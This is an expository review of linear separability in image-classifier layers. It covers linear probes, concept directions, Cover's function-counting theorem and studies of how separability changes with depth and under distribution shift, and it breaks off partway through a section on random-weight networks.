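# Linear separability in image networks and the case for concept directions

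## What does it mean for a layer to be linearly separable?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and produces a score for each of a fixed set of categories. It has many layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called its activations. Two sets of pictures are linearly separable in a layer if some flat boundary in the space of that layer's activations has one set on each side. In trained networks, such boundaries often exist both for the categories the network learned to predict and for things like wheels, stripes or the colour red. For objects, they usually become easier to find in layers closer to the output.

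Much work builds on this observation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted flat boundaries at each layer of a network to measure how separable the classes were there. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, went further and used the direction perpendicular to such a boundary to represent the concept itself. Separability is a weaker property than it sounds, so it may not fully justify that step.

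### From a picture to vectors

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. A filter in a convolutional layer is a small block of weights. The layer places the filter over a patch of the previous layer's output, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the results. It repeats this patch by patch to fill a grid of H rows and W columns, called a channel. A layer with D filters produces D channels, which together form a block of H × W × D numbers. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, the input image is a 224 × 224 × 3 block (the 3 channels are red, green and blue), and the last convolutional layer outputs a 7 × 7 × 2,048 block.

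A boundary separates points, so one first has to get points out of the block. There are three usual ways.

One can treat the D numbers at each position in the grid as a separate vector. Because the same filters produce the numbers at every position, *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) treats each position as another sample from the same D-dimensional space. A single picture then gives 49 activation vectors at the top of ResNet-50. Each vector is tied to a patch of the picture, which makes it useful for locating the wheel.

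Pooling averages each channel over the whole grid, leaving one vector of D numbers per picture. Alain and Bengio pooled ResNet-50's activations this way. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used the vectors at individual grid positions to outline a concept and pooled vectors to decide whether a picture contains it.

Flattening turns the whole block into one long vector, which has 100,352 numbers in the ResNet-50 case. Kim and colleagues treat convolutional layers this way. The early layers of Inception v3, another standard network, hold a few million numbers each, and the weights of a single classifier on them would take up gigabytes, so Alain and Bengio kept only a fixed random subset of the numbers.

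Whether a layer's activations are flattened or pooled affects what a boundary can pick out. A hyperplane between flattened vectors has separate weights for each position, so it can respond to stripes on the right of the picture and ignore stripes on the left. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found this kind of dependence on location in synthetic images whose contents they controlled. Any boundary between pooled vectors can be reproduced between flattened ones by using the same weights at every position, but the reverse does not hold.

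Zhou, Sun and colleagues use the fact that a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. The score of a picture's pooled vector is therefore exactly the average of a map of scores, one for each position vector. The yes-or-no decision does not break up this way, because a wheel that fills one position out of 49 can score high there but barely raise the average.

### Hyperplane, normal, threshold, projection

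In two dimensions a flat boundary is a line, in three a plane, and in D dimensions a hyperplane, a flat surface of D − 1 dimensions. It consists of all points x that satisfy

w · x = b

where w · x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D. The vector w is at right angles to the hyperplane and is its normal. The number b is the threshold. When w has length 1, w · x is the projection of x onto w, that is, how far x reaches in the direction of w, and w · x − b is the distance from x to the hyperplane, positive on one side and negative on the other. The decision rule is to answer "car" when w · x > b. Whatever else is true of x, in the D − 1 dimensions that run parallel to the hyperplane, has no effect on the answer.

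Suppose a layer has only two channels, and we have six image patches, three with a car and three without. Let w be the unit vector (0.8, 0.6), and let b = 2.7.

| Patch | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Projection w · x | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 4 | 1 | 3.8 | car |
| car | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | car |
| car | 1 | 4 | 3.2 | car |
| not car | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | not car |
| not car | 0 | 3 | 1.8 | not car |
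| not car | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | not car |

The rule classifies all six patches correctly. Neither channel could do this alone, because on channel 1 a car patch has the value 1 and a patch without a car has 2, and on channel 2 a car patch has 1 and a patch without a car has 3.

Some arrangements cannot be separated by a line, such as cars at (0, 0) and (1, 1) with the other patches at (0, 1) and (1, 0), even though a simple rule ("the two channels are equal") sorts them perfectly. Separability therefore depends on the form in which a layer holds information, and a layer can hold all the information needed to distinguish two classes in a form that no hyperplane can separate. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a lion, shown once as a picture and once as the raw code of an image file. The code contains more information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time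 to escape. Later layers of a network cannot hold more information about the input than earlier ones, but they can hold it in a form better suited to a flat boundary.

### Strict and graded separability

Two finite sets of points are strictly linearly separable when a hyperplane can divide them with no point on the wrong side. Nicolson and colleagues define separability this way, with one inequality for the examples of a concept and one for the counterexamples. They note in a footnote that real classifiers of this kind typically reach 80–95% accuracy, so the strict definition is an idealisation.

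Linear separability is also very easy to achieve in high dimensions. A hyperplane in D dimensions can split D + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points all happen to lie on one hyperplane. This means it can split three points in the plane, or more than 100,000 pictures in the flattened ResNet-50 block. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in some of their experiments, and they warn that a randomly chosen set of pictures also yields a boundary and therefore a direction. Finding a hyperplane that separates the pictures used to fit it is therefore hardly evidence of anything.

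A hyperplane should be judged on examples that were not used to fit it. For example, four new patches in the toy layer might be cars at (3, 0) and (2, 4) and patches without cars at (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their projections are 2.4, 4.0, 0.6 and 1.4. The car at (3, 0) falls below the threshold, so the held-out error is one in four. Another line, with w = (1, 0.6) and b = 2.8, also separates the original six patches without a mistake, and it classifies all four new ones correctly. The original six patches were not enough to determine which line to draw, and 30 pictures in 100,000 dimensions leave far more freedom in choosing a hyperplane.

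Graded separability is this held-out performance, and researchers usually measure it with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations while the network stays fixed. With many categories, the probe has one weight vector for each, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Alain and Bengio speak of the "degree of linear separability" and regard loss on validation data as more meaningful than loss on training data. They also note that fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A poor score is therefore unlikely to result from the choice of initial weights.

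Accuracy can still be misleading when a concept is rare. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained each classifier on twenty negative examples for every positive one, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be right on 20 out of 21 training examples. They report average precision, which is higher when the probe scores positive examples above negative ones.

### Class labels and concept labels

A probe needs labels, which can be either class labels or concept labels. Class labels are the categories the network learned to predict, such as the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet or the scene categories of Places365, which include kitchen and coast. Concept labels name properties that people find meaningful but that the network may not have been trained to predict. Alain and Bengio fitted their probes to class labels but noted that any other set of labels would work too. Kim and colleagues fitted theirs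 to colours, textures, objects and kinds of people, none of which were among the class labels of the networks they examined.

Finding that a layer linearly separates the network's classes is different from finding that it separates a concept such as "striped". The final layer of a classifier is itself a linear classifier, so a well-trained network has to make its classes roughly separable before that layer. Training does not directly require the network to do the same for "striped".

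Much of this research takes its concept labels from a single collection of images. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which merges five existing datasets. It has over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories (scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours). Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. Broden omits distinctions of position such as "left", so a black pixel on the left front leg of a cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Scenes and textures are labelled only for whole images. Of the 1,189 concepts that Fong and Vedaldi used, 682 had pixel-level masks.

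To match pixel labels to activation vectors, Zhou, Sun and colleagues shrank each mask to the layer's H × W grid, so that every position had its own list of concepts. They kept only objects and parts with at least ten images, which left 660 concepts, and trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each, since a position can be both "cat" and "leg". Probes trained on Broden can't show whether a layer separates a concept that Broden doesn't label.

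### Why separability does not choose the axes

Suppose somebody takes every activation vector x in a layer and replaces it with Ax, where A is any invertible matrix. This can rotate the space, stretch it, or mix the channels thoroughly. Replace the normal w with w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Then

w′ · (Ax) = wᵀA⁻¹Ax
= w · x

Every projection stays the same, so the same threshold gives the same decisions, and two sets are separable after the change exactly when they were separable before it. In the toy layer, let the new channel 1 be the sum of the two old channels and keep channel 2 unchanged. The new normal is (0.8, −0.2). The car patch at (4, 1) moves to (5, 1), and its projection is still 3.8. But channel 2, which used to count in favour of "car", now counts against it. We could also choose A so that the new channel 1 equals the car projection, which would give "car" its own channel.

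Transforming a layer's activations by an invertible matrix A also leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer's weights are transformed by A⁻¹, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to a 256-channel layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The rotated layer had exactly the same discriminative power, but the number of distinct Broden concepts that single channels matched fell by 80%. So the original axes may well be special, but showing this requires a test other than linear separability.

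Kornblith and colleagues note that gradient descent, the usual way of fitting a probe, moves first along the directions in which the data vary most. If A stretches some directions and shrinks others, and the fitting stops early, the probe may reach a different boundary and score differently. A pure rotation does not have this effect in the linear case. The set of boundaries that exist is therefore invariant, but the boundary that a particular training run finds is only approximately so.

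### Three claims of increasing strength

If a hyperplane separates "wheel" from other examples in held-out data, a probe can read the concept from the layer. This does not establish that the concept has its own direction there, or that the network uses that direction.

A concept has its own direction only if that direction responds to the concept itself and not to others that often appear with it. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) describe a case in which the normals for "car" and "red" are less than 90 degrees apart, and the car detector's examples are also classified as red. Nicolson and colleagues call such concepts entangled, so a vector labelled "striped" may represent both stripes and redness. The label comes from the images a researcher collected, and a low error does not guarantee that it fully describes the direction. The label may also be too broad. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026),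 a paper on vision-language models, points out that a colour probe fitted on blue does not measure yellow.

Whether the network uses a direction depends on the layers above. Projecting activations onto the direction and applying a threshold shows where in a picture a concept is present, but, as Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) emphasise in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, it does not show whether the prediction depends on that concept. Testing this requires changing the activations and observing the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports such a test on a language model, using a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Intervening on features selected for both their closeness to that direction and how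 active they were changed the behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as when features were selected for closeness alone.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives the clearest case in vision of a probe reading information that has little effect on the network's answer. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on an empty background. This kind of network carries one vector, called a token, for each patch of the image, plus a summary token for the whole image. They ran the network on pairs of images with different counts and copied single tokens from one run into the other. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the token of a single shape with over 90% accuracy, but copying that token made no difference to the answer. Since the copy replaced the entire vector, no direction within it can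 have mattered much to the answer in those layers.

This is partly built in, because a standard vision transformer computes its answer from the summary token, and at the last layer the other tokens can no longer affect that answer. But in one of the four-object examples, the effect had already disappeared by the last three of the twelve layers. In the middle layers, by contrast, the probe read the count poorly from the shape tokens, yet copying one of them could still flip the answer. The experiment used one small model and 20 pairs of artificial images, so we can't infer from it how common such mismatches are in ordinary classifiers. It does show that they occur in both directions, and that a network may use information in a vector even when a probe reads it poorly.

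## How separable are image representations, and how does this change with depth?

Early evidence that image representations are linearly separable, and more so near the output, comes from three studies from 2016 to 2018. Alain and Bengio measured how well each layer separates the classes the network learned to predict. Kim and colleagues made a similar measurement for concepts such as colours and objects, and Zhou and colleagues tested 660 concepts, but only at the last convolutional layer. Only Alain and Bengio quantified the change with depth, and they did so for class labels, so the studies give no figures for how the separability of other concepts changes with depth.

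### The network's own classes

Alain and Bengio fitted a probe after each of the 16 residual blocks in a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. Each block revises the previous block's output by adding a correction to it. The probes used pooled channels to classify images into 1,000 classes, so random guessing would give an error of 0.999. The blocks come in four groups, each with more channels than the one before.

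| Position of the probe | Channels | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Input picture | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error falls at every step except from block 7 to block 8, where it rises by 0.01. Most of the drop happens in the second half of the network, and the probe at block 14 is the first to classify more than half of the pictures correctly.

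Of the total drop of 0.68 in the probe's error, 0.53 occurs between blocks with the same number of channels, so the error doesn't fall only because wider layers give the probe more numbers to work with.

Pooling may distort the comparison more. It discards where things are in the picture, which probably reduces separability most in the early layers, because their channels respond to small local patterns that mean little without their arrangement. At the input, pooling leaves only the average amounts of red, green and blue. A hyperplane between flattened vectors might therefore do better in the early layers than the table suggests, and separability would then rise less steeply with depth.

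Even at the top layer, the best available probe misclassifies 31% of the pictures. Some of that error comes from the task, since ImageNet has many classes that look alike, such as breeds of dog, and confusing two of them counts as a full error. Still, calling the layer "linearly separable" overstates how well a linear probe can separate its classes.

For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio kept a random 1,000 numbers from each layer. The error again fell almost steadily with depth, though they reported it as colours on a diagram of the network. The comparison between layers is uneven because the probe used about one in 400 of the 426,320 numbers at one of the 17 places they probed, but a quarter of the roughly 4,000 at others. They acknowledge that they had no simple way to make this fair, but point out that 13 of the 17 places have more than 100,000 numbers. The experiment is decent evidence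 that separability rises with depth in Inception v3, but weak on how fast it rises.

They also probed a small network for handwritten digits, before and after almost every operation in it. Once they had trained the network, the error fell throughout, apart from a slight rise at the first fully connected layer. (Probes do surprisingly well on this network even before training, which complicates what a good score means.)

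Adding layers does not by itself make the classes more separable. In another experiment on digits, Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, far too deep to train normally, and added a connection that skipped the first half. The network then learned the task, but they found with probes that no useful signal passed through the bypassed half. Separability rises across the layers that training has put to use, which in a standard network such as ResNet-50 seem to be nearly all the layers. Alain and Bengio were surprised that it rises so regularly, because the training objective applies directly only to the last layer.

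### Colours, objects and parts

Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each concept activation vector and used the classifier's accuracy to judge where in the network the concept is learned. They measured accuracy on a held-out set of pictures one third the size of the training set. Accuracy rose towards the higher layers for objects and was high throughout the network for colours.

The result for colours makes sense, because whether a picture is mostly red is close to a weighted sum of its pixel values. A hyperplane can already separate mostly red pictures from others at the input, so later layers have little to add. Separability rises with depth only for properties that a hyperplane cannot easily separate using the pixels, such as whether there is a dog. Perhaps more interestingly, colours stay linearly separable near the top of networks that weren't trained to identify them.

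However, these curves are much less informative than the ResNet-50 table. Kim and colleagues show them in a plot and give no figures in the text. Each classifier only had to distinguish pictures of a concept from random pictures, which is easy for many concepts, and guessing would be right half the time if the two sets were equally large. The test sets may also have been very small. With 30 pictures of a concept and 30 random ones, only 15 would be left for testing, and classifying one more picture correctly would raise the accuracy by almost seven percentage points. The general pattern is plausible, but we can't tell from this study how steeply accuracy rises for objects, or compare that rise with the one for ImageNet classes.

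Zhou and colleagues tested many more concepts, in networks trained to classify scenes. They made the task harder with five rounds of hard negative mining, in which they found the negative examples that each detector was most likely to misclassify as positive and trained it on those.

They report mean average precision, which is the average precision of each concept's detector, averaged over all concepts. To get the average precision of a wheel detector, all the test examples are sorted by their score, highest first. At each wheel in the list, precision is the share of examples down to that point that are wheels, and average precision is the mean of these shares. For example, if six sorted examples are wheel, other, wheel, wheel, other, other, the shares at the three wheels are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the average precision is about 0.81. A detector that puts all wheels first gets 1, and one that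 scores at random gets roughly the share of wheels in the test set, which is about 0.05 if there are twenty negatives for each positive.

| Network | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.625 |
| VGG16 | 0.691 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.784 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.804 |

These values are far above chance, for labels that the networks had not learned to predict, but they are well short of clean separation. The six-example list above has about the same average precision as ResNet-50, and no threshold can divide it without a mistake, because one of the other examples scores higher than two of the wheels. Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so 0.804 is not an accuracy of 80% and does not determine how many mistakes a detector makes at a given threshold. The mean may also hide large differences between concepts, with some detectors close to perfect and others of little use.

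Zhou and colleagues compare the same place in four different networks, so their table doesn't show whether "wheel" is easier to detect in the last layer of ResNet-50 than halfway up. The networks are listed in order of depth, from 8 layers to 50, but depth is not the only difference between them. AlexNet has 256 channels in its last convolutional layer, compared with 2,048 in ResNet-50. VGG16 and ResNet-18 both have 512 channels and nearly the same number of layers, yet ResNet-18 scores much better, so something about its design or training must matter.

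### Labels the network did not learn

Later researchers asked whether separability still increases up to the final layer when the probe predicts something other than the classes the network was trained to predict. This is closer to probing for concepts such as "wheel" and "striped".

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel-wide images in ten classes. Probes for these classes reached 95% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7 in the 19-layer VGG-19 and by layer 20 in the 34-layer ResNet-34. The later layers, which the researchers call the tunnel, added very little to accuracy. The researchers then trained new probes on the same layers for ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. The accuracy of these probes fell in the tunnel, and in most experiments it was highest at the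 last layer before the tunnel. In the tunnel, then, the classes the network was trained on stayed about as separable as before, while other classes became less separable.

Networks that sort tiny images into ten classes are an extreme case, however. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how general the effect is by fitting 8,604 probes to 64 networks. They trained 52 of the networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and the rest on CIFAR. For each network and each outside dataset, they divided the probe's accuracy at the penultimate layer, which feeds the network's own linear classifier, by the best probe accuracy at any layer. This ratio, averaged over the outside datasets, was below 80% for 39 of the 64 networks and at least 95% for only four.

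The loss depended heavily on the training data. It was smaller when the network was trained on more classes, on higher-resolution images, or on images that were randomly cropped and flipped. Cropping and flipping alone raised the average share of accuracy kept from 64% to 78%. Whether the network was convolutional or a transformer mattered least of the factors Harun and colleagues examined. They also tested widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found a tunnel only in ResNet-50.

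ResNet-50, the exception, is also the design for which Alain and Bengio measured an almost unbroken rise in separability. The two results are compatible, since Alain and Bengio's concerns ImageNet's own classes and the later one concerns other datasets. Still, the best-known measurement of rising separability comes from a design in which labels outside the training set may not be most separable at the top.

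In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) averaged the penultimate-layer vectors of 100 pictures for each of several concepts in ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2. They then measured how much the activation patterns of individual pictures differed from the average. Pictures of cats, dogs and cars stayed close to their averages. Microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art form, varied more, and ImageNet has no class for either. This suggests that this layer organises unfamiliar concepts less tightly. It is weak evidence about separability, though, because widely scattered vectors can still lie on one side of a hyperplane. They did not fit probes, and they tested only two unfamiliar concepts.

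### Pictures unlike those the probe learned from

A probe can also be tested on out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures, which differ systematically from the training pictures, while the labels stay the same. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, studied this in frozen ResNets and vision transformers. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows land and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. Most water birds in the training pictures are on water, so a classifier can do well by using the background. Uselis and Oh therefore measured accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background and reported the lowest. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the rare combination is blond men.

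Uselis and Oh trained a probe at each layer on the ordinary training pictures. These are the lowest group accuracies for convolutional networks:

| Dataset | Penultimate layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

They chose the best earlier layer using images from the shifted distribution, so someone without such images might have chosen a worse one. But the layer just before the penultimate one did better than the penultimate one on all three datasets, so the result is unlikely to be due to lucky selection.

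A probe can score poorly on shifted pictures because the layer has no good hyperplane, or because training on ordinary pictures produced a different one. Uselis and Oh also trained probes on many shifted pictures, which helps to distinguish these causes. On Waterbirds, these probes scored 93.9% on the penultimate layer and 94.0% on the layer before it, so the penultimate layer did have a good hyperplane, but training on ordinary pictures had not found it. On CMNIST, a set of digits whose colours are a misleading clue to the label, the best earlier layer of a ResNet still scored 16.8 points higher than the penultimate layer after this training, so the penultimate layer itself seems to have become less separable.

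This matters for concept detectors, which researchers fit on one set of pictures and apply to others. If most of the striped objects in the training set are zebras, a hyperplane fitted in a layer near the top of the network may detect zebras instead of stripes, even when another hyperplane in the same layer would detect stripes.

The gains from earlier layers were much smaller in other settings. When Uselis and Oh added noise and other corruptions to CIFAR-10 images, the best earlier layer was two to five points better. On variants of ImageNet with unusual images or styles, it was at most about two points better. Vision transformers also gained less than ResNets. On the three datasets Uselis and Oh report for probes trained on shifted images, the differences were +1.1, +1.3 and −0.2 points for transformers and +16.8, +6.3 and +1.6 points for ResNets.

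### Vision transformers in 2026

Recent papers mostly treat separability as settled. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, write that it largely holds in many modern models, though it does not guarantee that a concept has a consistent direction. Researchers disagree more about which layer is best. Skean and colleagues (2025) found that the last layer was best in most vision transformers and that intermediate layers were better only in models trained to predict an image piece by piece. Other groups found that intermediate layers were better in transformers trained in other ways.

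Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, suspected that the disagreement came from the choice of data. Skean and colleagues had tested their vision models only on ImageNet, which was part of the models' training data. Odonnat and colleagues probed every layer of one vision transformer with 86 million parameters on eleven datasets, before and after training it further on each dataset. After further training, the last layers always did best. Before it, intermediate layers did better than the last ones on some datasets, and the gap grew as the images became less like the network's original training data. However, Odonnat and colleagues did not measure this similarity directly. They ranked the datasets by how well the further-trained network did on each, so a dataset could count as less similar just because it was harder.

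*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is a second, much larger study, covering 15 vision transformers, 18 datasets and nearly 90,000 probes. The models have between 22 million and 7 billion parameters, and only some learned from class labels. The researchers probed the output of every block and several points inside each block. They compared the best position with the usual choice, the output of the last block.

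The best position was up to ten percentage points better. For models of about 300 million parameters, the average gain over the 18 datasets was 4.4 points in a transformer trained on class labels and 1.7 in DINOv3, a recent model trained without labels. These gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best position after seeing the test results, and with so many positions, some will score higher by chance.

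Going back to an earlier layer, by choosing the best block output, recovered only 32% of the gain on average. Staying at the last block but probing the hidden layer of its feedforward network recovered 42%. The feedforward network processes each token separately, and its hidden layer is typically several times wider than the block's output, so a probe there has more numbers to work with. Across all models and datasets, this hidden layer in the final block was most often the best position. In the first Odonnat study, the same kind of hidden layer did very poorly near the end of the network when the data were unfamiliar. Probes in that study used only the summary token, while those in the later one used the average of all image patch tokens, which may account for the difference.

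Distance from the training data mattered here too. The gain from the best position was larger on datasets that were harder for all the models, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Odonnat and colleagues also trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption worsened, the best layer moved towards the input, which agrees with Uselis and Oh's results. Neither of the 2026 layer-by-layer studies included convolutional networks, so the evidence on those networks still comes largely from Harun and colleagues and from Uselis and Oh.

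Separability depends far more on the labels than on the layer. At the last block of the DINOv3 model, a probe distinguished 102 kinds of flower with 99.7% accuracy. On RxRx1, where the task is to identify which of more than a thousand genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received, accuracy was 5.1% at the last block and only 10.0% at the best position in the network.

Of the 18 datasets, DTD comes closest to testing concepts in the sense of Kim and colleagues, because its pictures are labelled with 47 texture words such as "striped" and "dotted". In the four models of about 300 million parameters, probes at the last block were between 72.6% and 83.9% accurate on DTD. Probing at the best position in each model raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, so textures in these transformers are about as readable at the last block as anywhere else.

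## Can a probe succeed without finding the concept?

A probe for "horse" can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with horses. If a layer has many dimensions and the probe has few training pictures, a hyperplane can separate almost any two groups of those pictures. Even a network with random weights can make classes easier to separate than they are in the pixels. Most pictures of horses also show grass, so a probe may pick out the horses by responding to the grass. The usual check, testing on new pictures, exposes a probe that has memorised its training pictures but not one that responds to grass.

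### More dimensions than pictures

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of dividing a set of points a hyperplane can achieve. Take N points in D dimensions and give each point one of two labels, which makes 2^N possible labellings. If the points are in general position, the number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

S(N, D) = 2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, D)]

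where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is zero if k is larger than n. General position means that the points have no special alignment: no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on, up to no D + 1 on a hyperplane.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points remains separable with at least one label for the new point. It remains separable with both labels if a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension of its freedom, so there are S(N, D − 1) labellings of this sort, and

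S(N + 1, D) = S(N, D) + S(N, D − 1)

A single point has two labellings, and applying the rule repeatedly from there gives the formula. Orhan, like Cover, counts only hyperplanes through the origin. Adding a threshold has the same effect as adding a channel that always equals 1, so D + 1 replaces D. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains this conversion.

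For four points in the plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two are the labellings in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

When N is at most D + 1, the sum includes every possible k and comes to 2^(N−1), so all 2^N labellings are separable. This also follows from counting unknowns. A hyperplane has D weights and a threshold, which makes D + 1 unknowns. Requiring w · x − b to be +1 for one label and −1 for the other gives N linear equations in those unknowns, and for points in general position these always have a solution.

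With more points, the share of separable labellings equals the chance of getting at most D heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This share is exactly one half at N = 2(D + 1), and in a wide layer it drops from almost one to almost zero near that number. In 2,048 dimensions, fewer than one labelling in a million cannot be separated with 3,800 pictures, and fewer than one in 100,000 can be separated with 4,400.

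| 100 pictures in ResNet-50 | Vectors | Dimensions | All labellings separable up to | Half separable at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, last layer | 100 | 2,048 | 2,049 vectors | 4,098 vectors |
| Flattened, last layer | 100 | 100,352 | 100,353 vectors | 200,706 vectors |
| Every position, 28 × 28 × 512 layer | 78,400 | 512 | 513 vectors | 1,026 vectors |

For any of the 1.3 × 10^30 ways to divide 100 pictures into two classes, a hyperplane can therefore separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels were random. This holds whether the vectors are pooled or flattened.

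Using every grid position as a separate vector instead gives far more vectors than dimensions. Several of the ResNet-50 layers that Alain and Bengio probed output a 28 × 28 × 512 block, so 100 pictures give 78,400 vectors in 512 dimensions. Fewer than one in 10^22,000 of the possible labellings of these vectors is linearly separable. Neighbouring positions look alike and often share a label, so the vectors are far from 78,400 independent tests, but a hyperplane that separated "wheel" positions from all others would still be a real finding. Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 probes also avoid the problem of having too few examples for the number of dimensions, since ImageNet has over a million training pictures and their pooled vectors had at most 2,048 numbers.

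Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and that fewer labellings are then separable. If all the points lie in one subspace, Cover's formula applies with the dimension of the subspace, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes. Häberle and Bölcskei extend the count to data made of several pieces, which can span different numbers of dimensions. They show that most labellings stop being separable when the number of points reaches twice the smallest of these dimensions, which can be far below twice the dimension of the layer. But this makes little difference for small sets of pictures. Even if 100 pictures filled only 60 dimensions, a hyperplane could separate more than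 98% of their labellings.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained one probe for each of 148 objects from Broden. Each object appears in at least 150 pictures and fills at least 1% of the picture. They trained each probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it, using flattened activations from the last group of blocks in ResNet-50. All 148 probes classified every training picture correctly, but their average accuracy was 81% on 200 new pictures per object, half of them with the object.

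Perfect separation also means that logistic regression, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used, has no best solution. Its loss falls as correct answers become more confident, so once every answer is correct, making w longer always lowers the loss further. Only the direction of w can converge, and the result depends on the algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent tends towards the hyperplane with the widest gap between the two groups, while Adam, another common method, gives clearly different weights. Two researchers with the same 100 pictures and the same network could therefore report different directions for "horse", both with a perfect fit.

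Testing on held-out pictures is the main control for this problem. Another is to shuffle the labels among the pictures and train the probe again. If the probe fits the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, its training score is not evidence that it found the concept. For 100 pictures in these layers, Cover's theorem already implies that it will fit both equally well. On held-out pictures, a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the training and test sets are probably not independent. This could happen if each picture had some of its 49 positions in each set, because the probe could then recognise individual pictures.

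Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many inputs might fit random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless, and they recommend reducing the number of inputs. (Kim and colleagues' significance test uses a related control, with directions fitted to randomly chosen pictures.)

### Networks with random weights

A probe can have high held-out accuracy even on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio probed their small network for handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random. Guessing would give an error of about 90%, but a probe on the raw pixels got only 8% of the test pictures wrong, so digits are an easy task even without a network. The error then fell to 2% as the pictures passed through the random layers.

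The biggest improvement came at the first ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The convolution before it is linear, so it can't create separability, because any hyperplane that separates the classes after the convolution corresponds to one that separates them before it.

A ReLU can create separability. Take the corners of a square again, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) in one group and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the other. Let one new channel be h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and another be h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The point (0, 0) stays at (0, 0), (1, 1) moves to (2, 1), and the other two points both move to (1, 0). Then h₁ − 2h₂ is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, so a line separates them. A random layer is unlikely to contain these two channels, but if it has enough channels, some weighted sum of them can also separate the groups.

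*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites several theorems showing that random networks can make data linearly separable if they are wide enough, with the required width depending on the geometry of the data. In the theorem by Xu and colleagues (2025), the width grows polynomially with the data's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. These theorems explain why an untrained network can help a probe, but one has to measure how much it helps with a particular concept.

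Wei and colleagues compared a vision transformer before and after training on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training pictures each. For each class, they searched for a hyperplane that has all 500 of its pictures on one side and as few as possible of the other 99,500. Their measure is

s = 1 − (number of other pictures on that side) / 500

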